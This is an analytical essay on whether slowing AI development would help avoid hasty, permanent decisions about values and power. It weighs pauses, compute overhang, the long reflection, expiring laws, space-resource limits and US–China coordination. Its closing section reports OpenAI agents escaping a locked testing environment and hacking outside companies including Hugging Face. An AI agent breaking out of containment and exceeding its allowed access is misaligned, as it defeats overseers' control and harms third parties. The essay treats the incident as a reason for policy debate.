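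David Denkenberger argued that the far future can be ignored only if a civilisation run by AI would be worth the same as one run by humans, to within one part in a billion. Barnett replied that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone the end of human control, in which case the gain would be a brief extra period on Earth. Denkenberger answered that even if humans were 99.9999999% certain to lose control eventually, the remaining chance would still involve astronomical stakes. By the same reasoning, a delay with even a small chance of changing which human-written rules become permanent could matter enormously, but this does not establish whether the effect would be good.

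### Authority that outlasts the pause

Barnett points out that a society can be cautious only by restricting what people do, which requires coercion. The longer a pause on AI lasts, the more coercion it may require.

His earlier essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) explains why. Barnett estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ computer operations, which then cost roughly $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, ordinary progress could bring the price back within about a decade. Many more people could then break the rules, and the authorities would have to monitor all of them.

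Better algorithms make the problem worse. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, though he writes here only for himself. Suppose the leading developer pauses, while a secret project with a fraction s of its computing power keeps improving its algorithms at the old rate. The secret project catches up after

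8 log₂(1/s) months.

With 10% of the leader's computing power, this takes a little over two years, and with 1% it takes about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, since algorithm researchers also need computers for experiments. But algorithmic research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a large data centre. Barnett thinks stopping it would require an unprecedented monitoring system and police who suppress what people normally regard as free speech. He illustrates this with a world Bostrom once imagined, where everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that computers constantly monitor.

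*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from the 2023 debate, concludes that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett is less certain, but he thinks a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He argues that the distrust and corruption created by such a state might remain even after it lifted the pause. He compares this to East Germany, where decades of communist rule still influence how people vote.

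The comparison offers some comfort, because the East German state lasted only about forty years. A government that prevents AGI also denies itself the main tools that could make a regime permanent. Existing AI could help it monitor people far more closely than the East German police did, but that would not guarantee it a billion years in power. The greatest danger may come when the pause ends, because the authority that enforced it could make its emergency powers permanent if it also controls the first AGI.

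Temporary restrictions have a mixed record:

- Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which involves combining genetic material from different organisms.
- A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963.
- After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out.

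Barnett estimates a 10% to 50% chance of an open-ended AI ban that delays advanced AI by more than ten years. A ban might persist because nobody can prove that a new system is safe, or because people who fear for their jobs want to keep it.

Security powers can also outlive the reasons for them. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) says that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians so it could continue its surveillance. This shows how long officials may hold on to such a power, but the restriction did not last, and civilians now use strong encryption every day.

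Carlsmith responds to the worry about enforcement by arguing that a pause of a few years could rely mostly on controlling hardware. Only a handful of companies, including ASML and TSMC, can make the most advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could monitor these without reading every researcher's messages. An agency could also approve new systems without owning any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

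This works less well between rival countries. Suppose the US wants an international agency's permission to build a more powerful system. The agency may need to see how the system works to judge whether it is safe, and the US will fear that some of the inspectors are passing its secrets to China. The countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything in one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. Both solutions concentrate power. Carlsmith says this is his most salient worry about restraining AI, though he adds that unrestrained development may concentrate power too.

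He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and adding sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless somebody renews them. Governments could still renew the powers repeatedly, as Germany's three-month suspension illustrates, but they would at least have to decide again in public each time.

Studies of how often governments have given up emergency powers would help test this objection, as would trials of how much inspectors can verify by monitoring chips alone. If monitoring chips is enough, the objection mainly counts against bans that last for decades or try to control ideas. If inspectors would need to monitor private research from the first year, it counts against almost any international pause.

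### Who would lead a later transition

A slower transition might also put different people in charge. The most advanced AI companies are now in the US. If democracies slow down and authoritarian states do not, the authoritarian states could catch up and eventually gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously and thinks some advocates of AI safety have been unwilling to admit it. He notes that the leader could lose its advantage even under an agreement binding everyone, either because rivals would have time to catch up or because countries would have to share secrets to get new systems approved.

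The opposing claim is that a later transition could take place under better institutions. Carlsmith suggests that with more time, governments might prepare to bring AI into society in ways that preserve checks and balances. A democracy's lead in AI is worth little if one person or faction uses AI to seize control of the country during the rush.

A simple calculation can help compare these claims. Suppose a fast transition gives an 80% chance that a democracy leads and a 50% chance that a leading democracy remains accountable to its people. The chance of both is 40%. If delay reduces the chance of democratic leadership to 60%, the chance of remaining accountable has to rise to about 67% to make up for it. Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation shows that accountability matters as well as the size of a democracy's lead, and that delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces that lead.

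A pause also changes which generation makes the decisions. Barnett argues in his 2023 essay that if human values are fragile, they can go wrong through ordinary cultural change as well as through badly designed AI. A pause of a thousand years would leave the decisions to people whose values nobody can predict. Most adults alive at the start of a ten-year pause would still be alive at the end, so this objection applies mainly to very long delays.

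Rivals might agree to slow down together, so that neither has to give up its position. Carlsmith suggests that AI rivalry may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In his example, both countries fear extinction, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. He disputes the common view that AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

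The game can be adapted to a case where AI is safe but haste makes institutions worse. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country's leaders, assuming they have an even chance of winning if both sides race.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Their country slows down** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Their country races** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Each country does better by matching its rival, slowing down if the rival slows down and racing if the rival races. Both could therefore end up slowing down or both racing, depending on what they expect of each other. But these numbers are based on the assumption that leaders regard their own hurried institutions as poor. If they think a world run on their terms would be worth 0.9 even if they set it up in a hurry, they will prefer to race whatever the rival does. Cooperation may therefore be harder when the danger is poor values than when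 it is extinction, because everyone who believes in the risk of extinction fears it, while leaders with poor values may not see those values as a danger.

The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the leading democracy is, how quickly others are catching up, and whether democratic institutions are growing stronger. It is strong against one country slowing down alone for longer than its lead. A country that is a year ahead could slow down for several months and still be first. The objection is much weaker against an agreement that leaves everyone in the same relative position, if inspectors can verify it without spreading secrets.

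### A backlog of computing power

A pause could make the eventual transition more abrupt. If factories keep making chips while the law forbids using them to train more powerful AI, computing power accumulates, creating what is often called a compute overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use the whole stock at once, and Barnett warns that AI capabilities might jump almost overnight. The transition would then begin later, but there would be even less time to make decisions during it.

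If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year during a three-year pause, the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, developers would end the pause with about 16 times as much computing power as they had at the start. If algorithms also kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, each unit of computing power would achieve as much as about 23 units did before. Together, these changes would allow a jump equivalent to multiplying the original computing power by roughly 350.

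This is close to the worst case. Companies buy chips largely because they expect to use them, so a credible pause would reduce investment. Governments could limit chip production as well as training, and they could end the pause gradually to prevent a sudden jump. If computing power continued to grow 2.5-fold a year after a three-year pause, and regulators let the largest permitted training run grow fivefold a year, developers would need about four years to work through the backlog of hardware. But the enforcement authority would have to stay in place for those four years, which increases the risk that emergency powers become permanent.

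A backlog might also keep the pause from ever ending. Barnett observes that if people see a jump coming, they may extend the pause to avoid it, which makes the backlog larger and the pause even harder to end.

Carlsmith mentions a related concern, that built-up progress could harm a society that has not adapted to it. People usually learn to manage a technology by using it. Barnett gives aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia as examples of technologies that became safer because people found problems in everyday use and fixed them. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, Hanson similarly says it would be hard to learn to control powerful AI while preventing it from existing. A legislature that had never dealt with advanced AI might write no better rules after a pause than before one.

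There is good reason to let people keep using existing AI systems during a pause, because legislatures, courts and companies could continue learning from them. In the 2023 debate, participants broadly agreed that a successful pause would ban the training of the most powerful models while allowing smaller ones and possibly new uses. The comparison with aeroplanes also has a limit, because engineers can redesign an aeroplane after a crash, but it may be impossible to revise a constitution that AI enforces permanently.

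Data on how chip orders respond to restrictions would show how large a backlog of chips is likely to be. This objection has little force unless there is a backlog, and even then it is an argument against pausing training while chip production continues and then lifting every limit at once. It would be an argument against any kind of slowdown only if governments could neither restrict chips nor end a pause in stages.

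### If nobody knows whether delay would help

Someone who has considered these objections may no longer know whether slowing AI would improve or worsen the values that become permanent. What they should do depends on the kind of ignorance they face.

They might conclude that the chances are equal. The long-run benefits and harms would then cancel out, leaving only the predictable effects to consider. For people now alive, the benefits of advanced AI would usually favour speed, as Barnett says, unless delay also made AI safer. He accepts this exception, and would gladly wait a year if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. On the impersonal view, a ten-year wait would still cause a tiny loss, with no benefit to offset it.

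More often, people don't have a settled estimate, and further evidence could change their minds. The government in the earlier example sees 51% to 49% odds of a delay making the future 0.1% better rather than 0.1% worse, an expected benefit of 0.002%. If a year of research would move the 51% estimate to either 60% or 42%, with equal probability, the government could then delay only if the estimate rose to 60%, when the expected benefit would be 0.02%. There is a 50% chance of that, so waiting for the research has an expected benefit of 0.01%, five times that of committing now. Barnett's complaint about fragile estimates is therefore a good argument for finding out more before choosing either a long pause or maximum speed.

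The calculation assumes that the government will still be able to slow AI down a year later. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could permanently lose this ability, perhaps without noticing at the time. He recommends measures that would require relatively little sacrifice today and would let them restrain AI in future. Carlsmith similarly supports "building the brakes", so that people can slow down if they find stronger evidence that they need to.

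Unlike a pause, these preparations do not require knowing yet whether a long delay would be good. But they still give somebody power over AI development, and that power could last. In the government's example, the benefit of waiting for research disappears if there is a 10% chance that the new powers become permanent and make the future 0.1% worse. The value of preparing to slow down therefore depends partly on whether anyone could force the officials who hold these powers to give them up.

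## Slowing irreversible decisions rather than all of AI

Governments could gain time before permanent decisions without slowing all AI research. They could slow only the fastest stage of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They could also let AI advance but postpone particular decisions, such as who owns other star systems and what rights digital minds have.

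Slowing only the last part of an AI transition would delay its benefits to people now alive far less than slowing all of it. Suppose the transition takes ten years, and the last year brings most of the change and most of the new medicine. Running the whole transition at a third of the speed would delay its end by 20 years, while slowing only the last year that much would delay it by two. In the adapted version of Bostrom's model, where AI is safe and people can expect 1,400 years of life after a launch, a 20-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive only if it makes that life about 63% better, while a two-year delay has to make it only 5% better. Postponing claims to distant galaxies would hold up no medicine, so even someone who cares only about people now alive could accept it and lose almost nothing.

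People can postpone a decision only while they can stop others from making it. A faction that took over a powerful government during a year of very fast AI progress could ignore any agreement to leave the stars unclaimed. Postponing decisions may therefore also require slowing the fastest stage of AI progress somewhat.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is the long reflection, a period of safety in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible steps. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) cites a description from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In it, civilisation spends perhaps tens of thousands of years on the question of what is ultimately valuable before deciding, for example, whether to spread to the stars.

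In *The Precipice*, Ord makes this the second of three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level, then reflects, and only then sets out to fulfil its potential. Supporters disagree about how long the second stage should last. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) quotes suggestions ranging from centuries (Ord's book) to perhaps a million years (a 2018 interview with MacAskill).

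MacAskill has described ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters. One reason he gives for such a long reflection is that Aristotle was brilliant and deeply committed to ethics, yet defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. Another is that the wait would be short compared with the billions of years civilisation might last. If civilisation lasts a billion years at a constant level of value, a 10,000-year wait would lose 0.001% of the total value, and a million-year wait would lose 0.1%. On the impersonal view, even a small improvement in humanity's values could make up for the loss from the shorter wait.

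### Hanson's objection and the replies

Hanson thinks people would lose much more freedom. The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* reproduces the main steps of his argument. He argues that many small local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that whole cities would depend on cars, but rebuilding those cities now would be ruinously expensive. To prevent all such changes for centuries, an authority would have to control ordinary life far more closely than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says such an authority would deserve the name "world government".

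He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of debate might come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the attempt, and a regime meant to avoid locking anything in might itself become permanent.

A related objection is that humanity would have to make some of the decisions the reflection is supposed to postpone before it could begin. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power. If people enhanced their minds to reflect better, they would already have settled whether humans should redesign themselves. Some 500 generations would have to give up new technologies for the sake of distant descendants, unless people lived much longer, and the reflection was meant to consider that change too.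 Whoever broke the agreement first might also gain control of the galaxy, and expecting someone to do so would make everyone else less willing to wait. The wiki entry *Long reflection* reports the conclusion that humanity's strategy may not divide neatly into a safety stage followed by a values stage.

Some replies on the forum defend a looser version. One commenter suggested allowing many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as people keep searching for the truth and refuse any change that is irreversible even in principle. Another answered that reversal always depends on the effort and resources people will commit, so perhaps nothing short of extinction is irreversible. This makes the boundary hard to define, but some cases are clear. People cannot recall a probe that has passed beyond the reach of signals from home, or easily repeal a constitution that loyal AI systems enforce. A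 rule against those two things would not affect most of ordinary life.

Other commenters pointed out that humans lived with very little technological change for tens of thousands of years, and that many political movements still resist change. This suggests that a static society is possible. It also supports Hanson's fear, because people who are comfortable in a static society have less reason to change it.

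The dispute is partly about values. One commenter would prefer even an endless reflection to a future in which AGI destroys humanity or competition between brain emulations strips away what people care about. Hanson described an economy of such emulations in his book *The Age of Em*. A commenter defending his position thought even an unconstrained version of that world would be better than an endless reflection.

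Stocker considers whether computers could finish the reflection within days, which would avoid some of these political problems. He replies that people could still go badly wrong while building the computers. It is also hard to know when an AI's moral advice is good, as discussed earlier.

More time might not improve people's values. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are too flawed to be ready for extremely powerful technology, and that correcting these flaws would take a long time and might fail. Stocker doubts that there is one best way to live for everyone to discover. Athens and Sparta each achieved things that the other could not, and no amount of thought would have combined them. If he is right, the extra time would be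 better spent negotiating fair terms between different ways of life than waiting for agreement.

Hanson allows that people might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to consider especially important actions. His objection is very strong against freezing society for 10,000 years, but weak against leaving other star systems unclaimed for 20 years.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's later essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a more general goal. A viatopia is an intermediate stage from which society is likely to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. People can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing where they will end up. For example, a teenager with no idea what career to choose can still see that an education will keep more careers open.

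MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism and protopianism. Utopianism aims at a particular ideal society. He rejects it because most past utopias now look horrible, and ours would probably look just as bad to wiser descendants. Protopianism, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, means solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this isn't enough for the transition to superintelligence, because many huge problems will arrive together and people will need some way to rank them.

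MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts from John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, and the ability to trade and avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

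MacAskill's list does not yet settle how fast to develop AI. He faults protopianism because it does not show whether people should accelerate AI to cure diseases or slow down to become wiser. But his own list includes both wealth and technology and keeping options open, and he does not say how much of one to give up for the other. He also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. This brings back Hanson's problem, because people would still need some way to leave.

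### Laws that expire

MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) contains more specific proposals, though he warns that many of them may be misguided or even harmful. One is that every major new law or institution should end on a set date unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea. He wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation", and that every constitution and law therefore expires naturally after 19 years.

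Jefferson's argument assumes that generations replace each other. If AI ended ageing, the people voting on whether to renew a law might be the same ones who wrote it. They would have had time to change their minds, but there would be no new generation to disagree with them.

Nineteen years could also be far too long during a fast transition, as Intelsat's nine years under interim rules suggested. MacAskill therefore mentions measuring a law's life by the amount of computation done since it passed. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a law set to last for 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate would expire in a little over three years. If growth sped up, the law would expire sooner, even if no one had foreseen the change.

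Expiry dates can also make agreement easier. MacAskill credits Intelsat's temporary terms with helping to bring in countries that might have refused to accept permanent American leadership.

An expiry clause mainly shifts the burden of persuasion from those who want to change a rule to those who want to keep it. If a treaty between five powers is permanent and can be amended only unanimously, one satisfied power can keep a bad rule forever. If the treaty instead expires unless all five agree to renew it, one dissatisfied power can end it, even if its rules are good. If each power has an independent 95% chance of supporting renewal each time, the treaty has a 77% chance of surviving its first renewal but only an 8% chance of surviving ten. Expiry clauses are therefore a poor way to protect something people are already sure about, such as a ban on torture. MacAskill recommends them where nobody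 yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AI systems, the use of space and perhaps the governance of a project to build AGI.

Some decisions are hard to reverse even when they come with an expiry date. If a government gave companies a 20-year licence to launch probes to other galaxies, the probes could not be brought back when the licence expired. If it gave digital minds the vote for a trial period, they would be able to vote on whether to continue the trial. For such decisions, temporarily banning the act keeps more options open than temporarily permitting it.

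### Limits on claiming space

MacAskill and the article *Beyond Existential Risk* both suggest temporary restrictions on owning or using resources in space. Governments could forbid anyone to own certain resources, limit how much anyone may use, or require international approval for each claim. They could begin with informal norms or non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space. The restrictions could also take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of Earth's.

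The 1% trigger might leave governments little time to negotiate. If the space economy grew as fast as the solar collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury scheme, which multiply nearly 500-fold every five years, it would go from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to matching it in less than four years. Intelsat's members took about that long to negotiate their permanent agreements, and they had much less to argue about. Governments would need to agree on the restrictions in advance, so that they could take effect when the trigger was reached.

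MacAskill thinks a small change of wording now could matter a lot. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the solar system's other bodies contain vastly more resources than the Moon. A clause in a new space law could require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless inspectors verified that the purpose was scientific. He suspects that few people would object, since hardly anyone in space law expects rapid settlement within 10 to 30 years. The same disbelief makes it hard to get governments to discuss the subject seriously. The US is also currently very permissive about private extraction of space resources.

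A ban on expanding into space seems one of the better proposals for avoiding hasty decisions. Rockets and solar collectors are much easier to see than changes to software, so enforcing the ban would require less intrusion into private life than a pause on AI research. The ban would also stop one country from using the solar system's resources to outgrow the others. However, it would fail if one country became so strong on Earth that it could safely ignore the rest.

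### Slowing the fastest stage

Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once, but MacAskill thinks laws against improving AI software would be hard to enforce and rival countries may face a prisoner's dilemma. If the US and China both promised to slow down, either could break its promise and overtake the other before anyone noticed.

He is more hopeful because the two governments would meet this choice repeatedly. Let R be what each country gains in a period when both slow down, T what a country gains by racing alone, and P what each gains when both race. If one country's cheating makes both race from then on, honouring the agreement is the better choice when

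w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where w is the probability that there will be another period. With values of 3, 4 and 1 for R, T and P, the agreement holds if w is at least one third.

In an intelligence explosion, though, one period of cheating could win the contest, making later periods irrelevant. A country that cheats unnoticed for three months gains an eightfold advantage if capability can double every month, but only about a 1.2-fold advantage if it can double once a year. The agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side can catch the other cheating. MacAskill thinks that with realistic spying and hacking, neither side could hide an acceleration for long.

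His other reason for hope is that leaders may dislike very rapid change. An economy that doubled every six months would be highly destabilising, and people already in power have the most to lose from a new world order. That risk might restrain a president who was comfortable with the present balance of power, but is less likely to restrain one who expected to end up dominant.

If both sides wanted to slow down, they could keep the computing power of different companies separate, since MacAskill estimates that pooling it would roughly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. They could require safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI. They could also limit how many chips or power stations anyone builds each year, which inspectors could check more easily than software. Governments could give AI systems a right to payment for their work, which would slow research by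 making it more expensive and would benefit the systems if they turned out to have interests of their own.

Keeping humans in the loop, so that important research decisions wait for a person, would also act as a speed limit. Suppose human decisions take up a fraction h of each research cycle, and AI does the rest a times faster than before. The whole cycle then speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/a).

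If humans still do a tenth of the research work at their usual speed and AI does the rest 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about nine times faster, and no improvement in AI could make it more than ten times faster. But a developer who removed the humans would gain a large advantage, so competitors would have to trust each other to keep them or submit to inspection.

### The danger of a single leader

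Much of MacAskill's plan relies on one country or alliance being far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. The US might build such a lead by investing, protecting better against theft, restricting chip exports and recruiting Chinese researchers. China might agree to let the US go first if the US could credibly promise to share power and respect Chinese sovereignty. MacAskill thinks the US should be willing to offer this, since a guaranteed share of enormous wealth is better than a gamble on having all of it.

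But a project with a big enough lead to slow down safely may also be able to dominate everyone else. MacAskill fears that the project that controls superintelligence could gradually become a world government. Its board would decide whom the AI obeys and what to do when its constitution is unclear, and AI could soon be doing more than 99% of the world's work. A promise to share power would be hard to enforce against such a project. The parties could make the promise binding by having AI systems enforce it, but that would create the kind of permanent arrangement that slowing down was meant to postpone.

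One argument favours a single decision-maker. One model in *No Easy Eutopia* calculates the future's value by multiplying separate factors together, which gives an expected value of about 0.03 for five independent factors. If one person made all the decisions and did equally well or badly on every factor, the expected value would be 1/6, more than five times as high, because a low score on one factor would no longer drag down high scores on the others. MacAskill accepts this implication of the model but gives reasons for caution. People are poor judges of who would act responsibly, especially when judging themselves, and those who gain power may not use it as they had intended. The calculation also assumes the leader is chosen at random, whereas MacAskill has argued elsewhere that would-be dictators are worse than average.

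MacAskill therefore prefers arrangements that divide power inside the leading group. That group could be a country with several strong AI companies and firm protections against a takeover, an alliance of democracies that can check each other, or a global project. A joint project with China now looks politically impossible, but he notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners in the late 1970s after several wars. Even without a joint project, other democracies have some bargaining power, because Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry and new factories take a long time to build.

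### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, some of the people building AI began asking for ways to slow it down. That month OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach shook even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading supporter of fast progress. He said developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" around the new capabilities.

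A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" with over 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text and a count showing that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their request resembles the preparations that Carlsmith and Peter Barnett recommend, and it applies to the stage when AI improves AI, not to AI in general.

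The letter's main reason is that AI may soon advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It says society may need time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It does not mention permanent values or the concentration of power. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. The phrase could also cover lock-in, but nothing else in the letter suggests the signatories were thinking of it.

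Some personal statements came closer to the subject of lock-in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual companies, should determine the pace of progress. A colleague of his hoped that a slower pace would help people see the value of "a healthy ecology of minds" and avoid a dull, uniform future. In the discussion, people raised lock-in itself mainly as a danger of slowing down. Daniel Faggella, a commentator who supported the letter, called it a step towards the middle ground between international tyranny and the release of uncontrollable AGI.

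Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI models without halting their training. Amodei attributes his change of mind to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the Hugging Face attack. He lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption among the serious risks of AI. He wants to use an extra year or two mainly to make AI systems safer. He also writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. This is close to the argument about haste, but he treats the time for deliberation as an additional benefit and does not suggest that the results of a hurried decision might be permanent.

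Amodei does worry about who holds power, and he warns against leaving AI to authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the US and its allies keep their lead during a slowdown. In a January 2026 essay, he also discussed how democracies might abuse powerful AI and supported legislation to protect civil liberties (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His plan resembles MacAskill's idea of using a lead to slow down, and it carries the same risk that the leader will become too powerful.

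His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Such evaluators could also look for the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, if instructed to.

Governments have moved less far. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. He also welcomes the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The hotline might help the two countries catch accidents early, and further talks could eventually cover limits on speed, but neither government has promised to slow down. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The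 AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance, which suggests it would be hard to persuade China to let the US go first.

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published in November, outlines legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself, and it would regulate the pace of the most advanced AI development generally. The speed limits come closest to MacAskill's proposal to slow the intelligence explosion. Amodei again describes the danger as misuse and loss of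 control, and calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence itself, which encourages others to race too.

None of the five principles concerns ownership of space, the rights of digital minds or the expiry of new powers. Any measure that lengthens the fastest stage would give people more time to think about those questions, whatever its purpose. But if the aim is only to make AI safe, developers can speed up again once evaluators confirm that their systems reliably follow instructions. That is also when a government or company could first trust AI to enforce its rules permanently, and when postponing such decisions would matter most.
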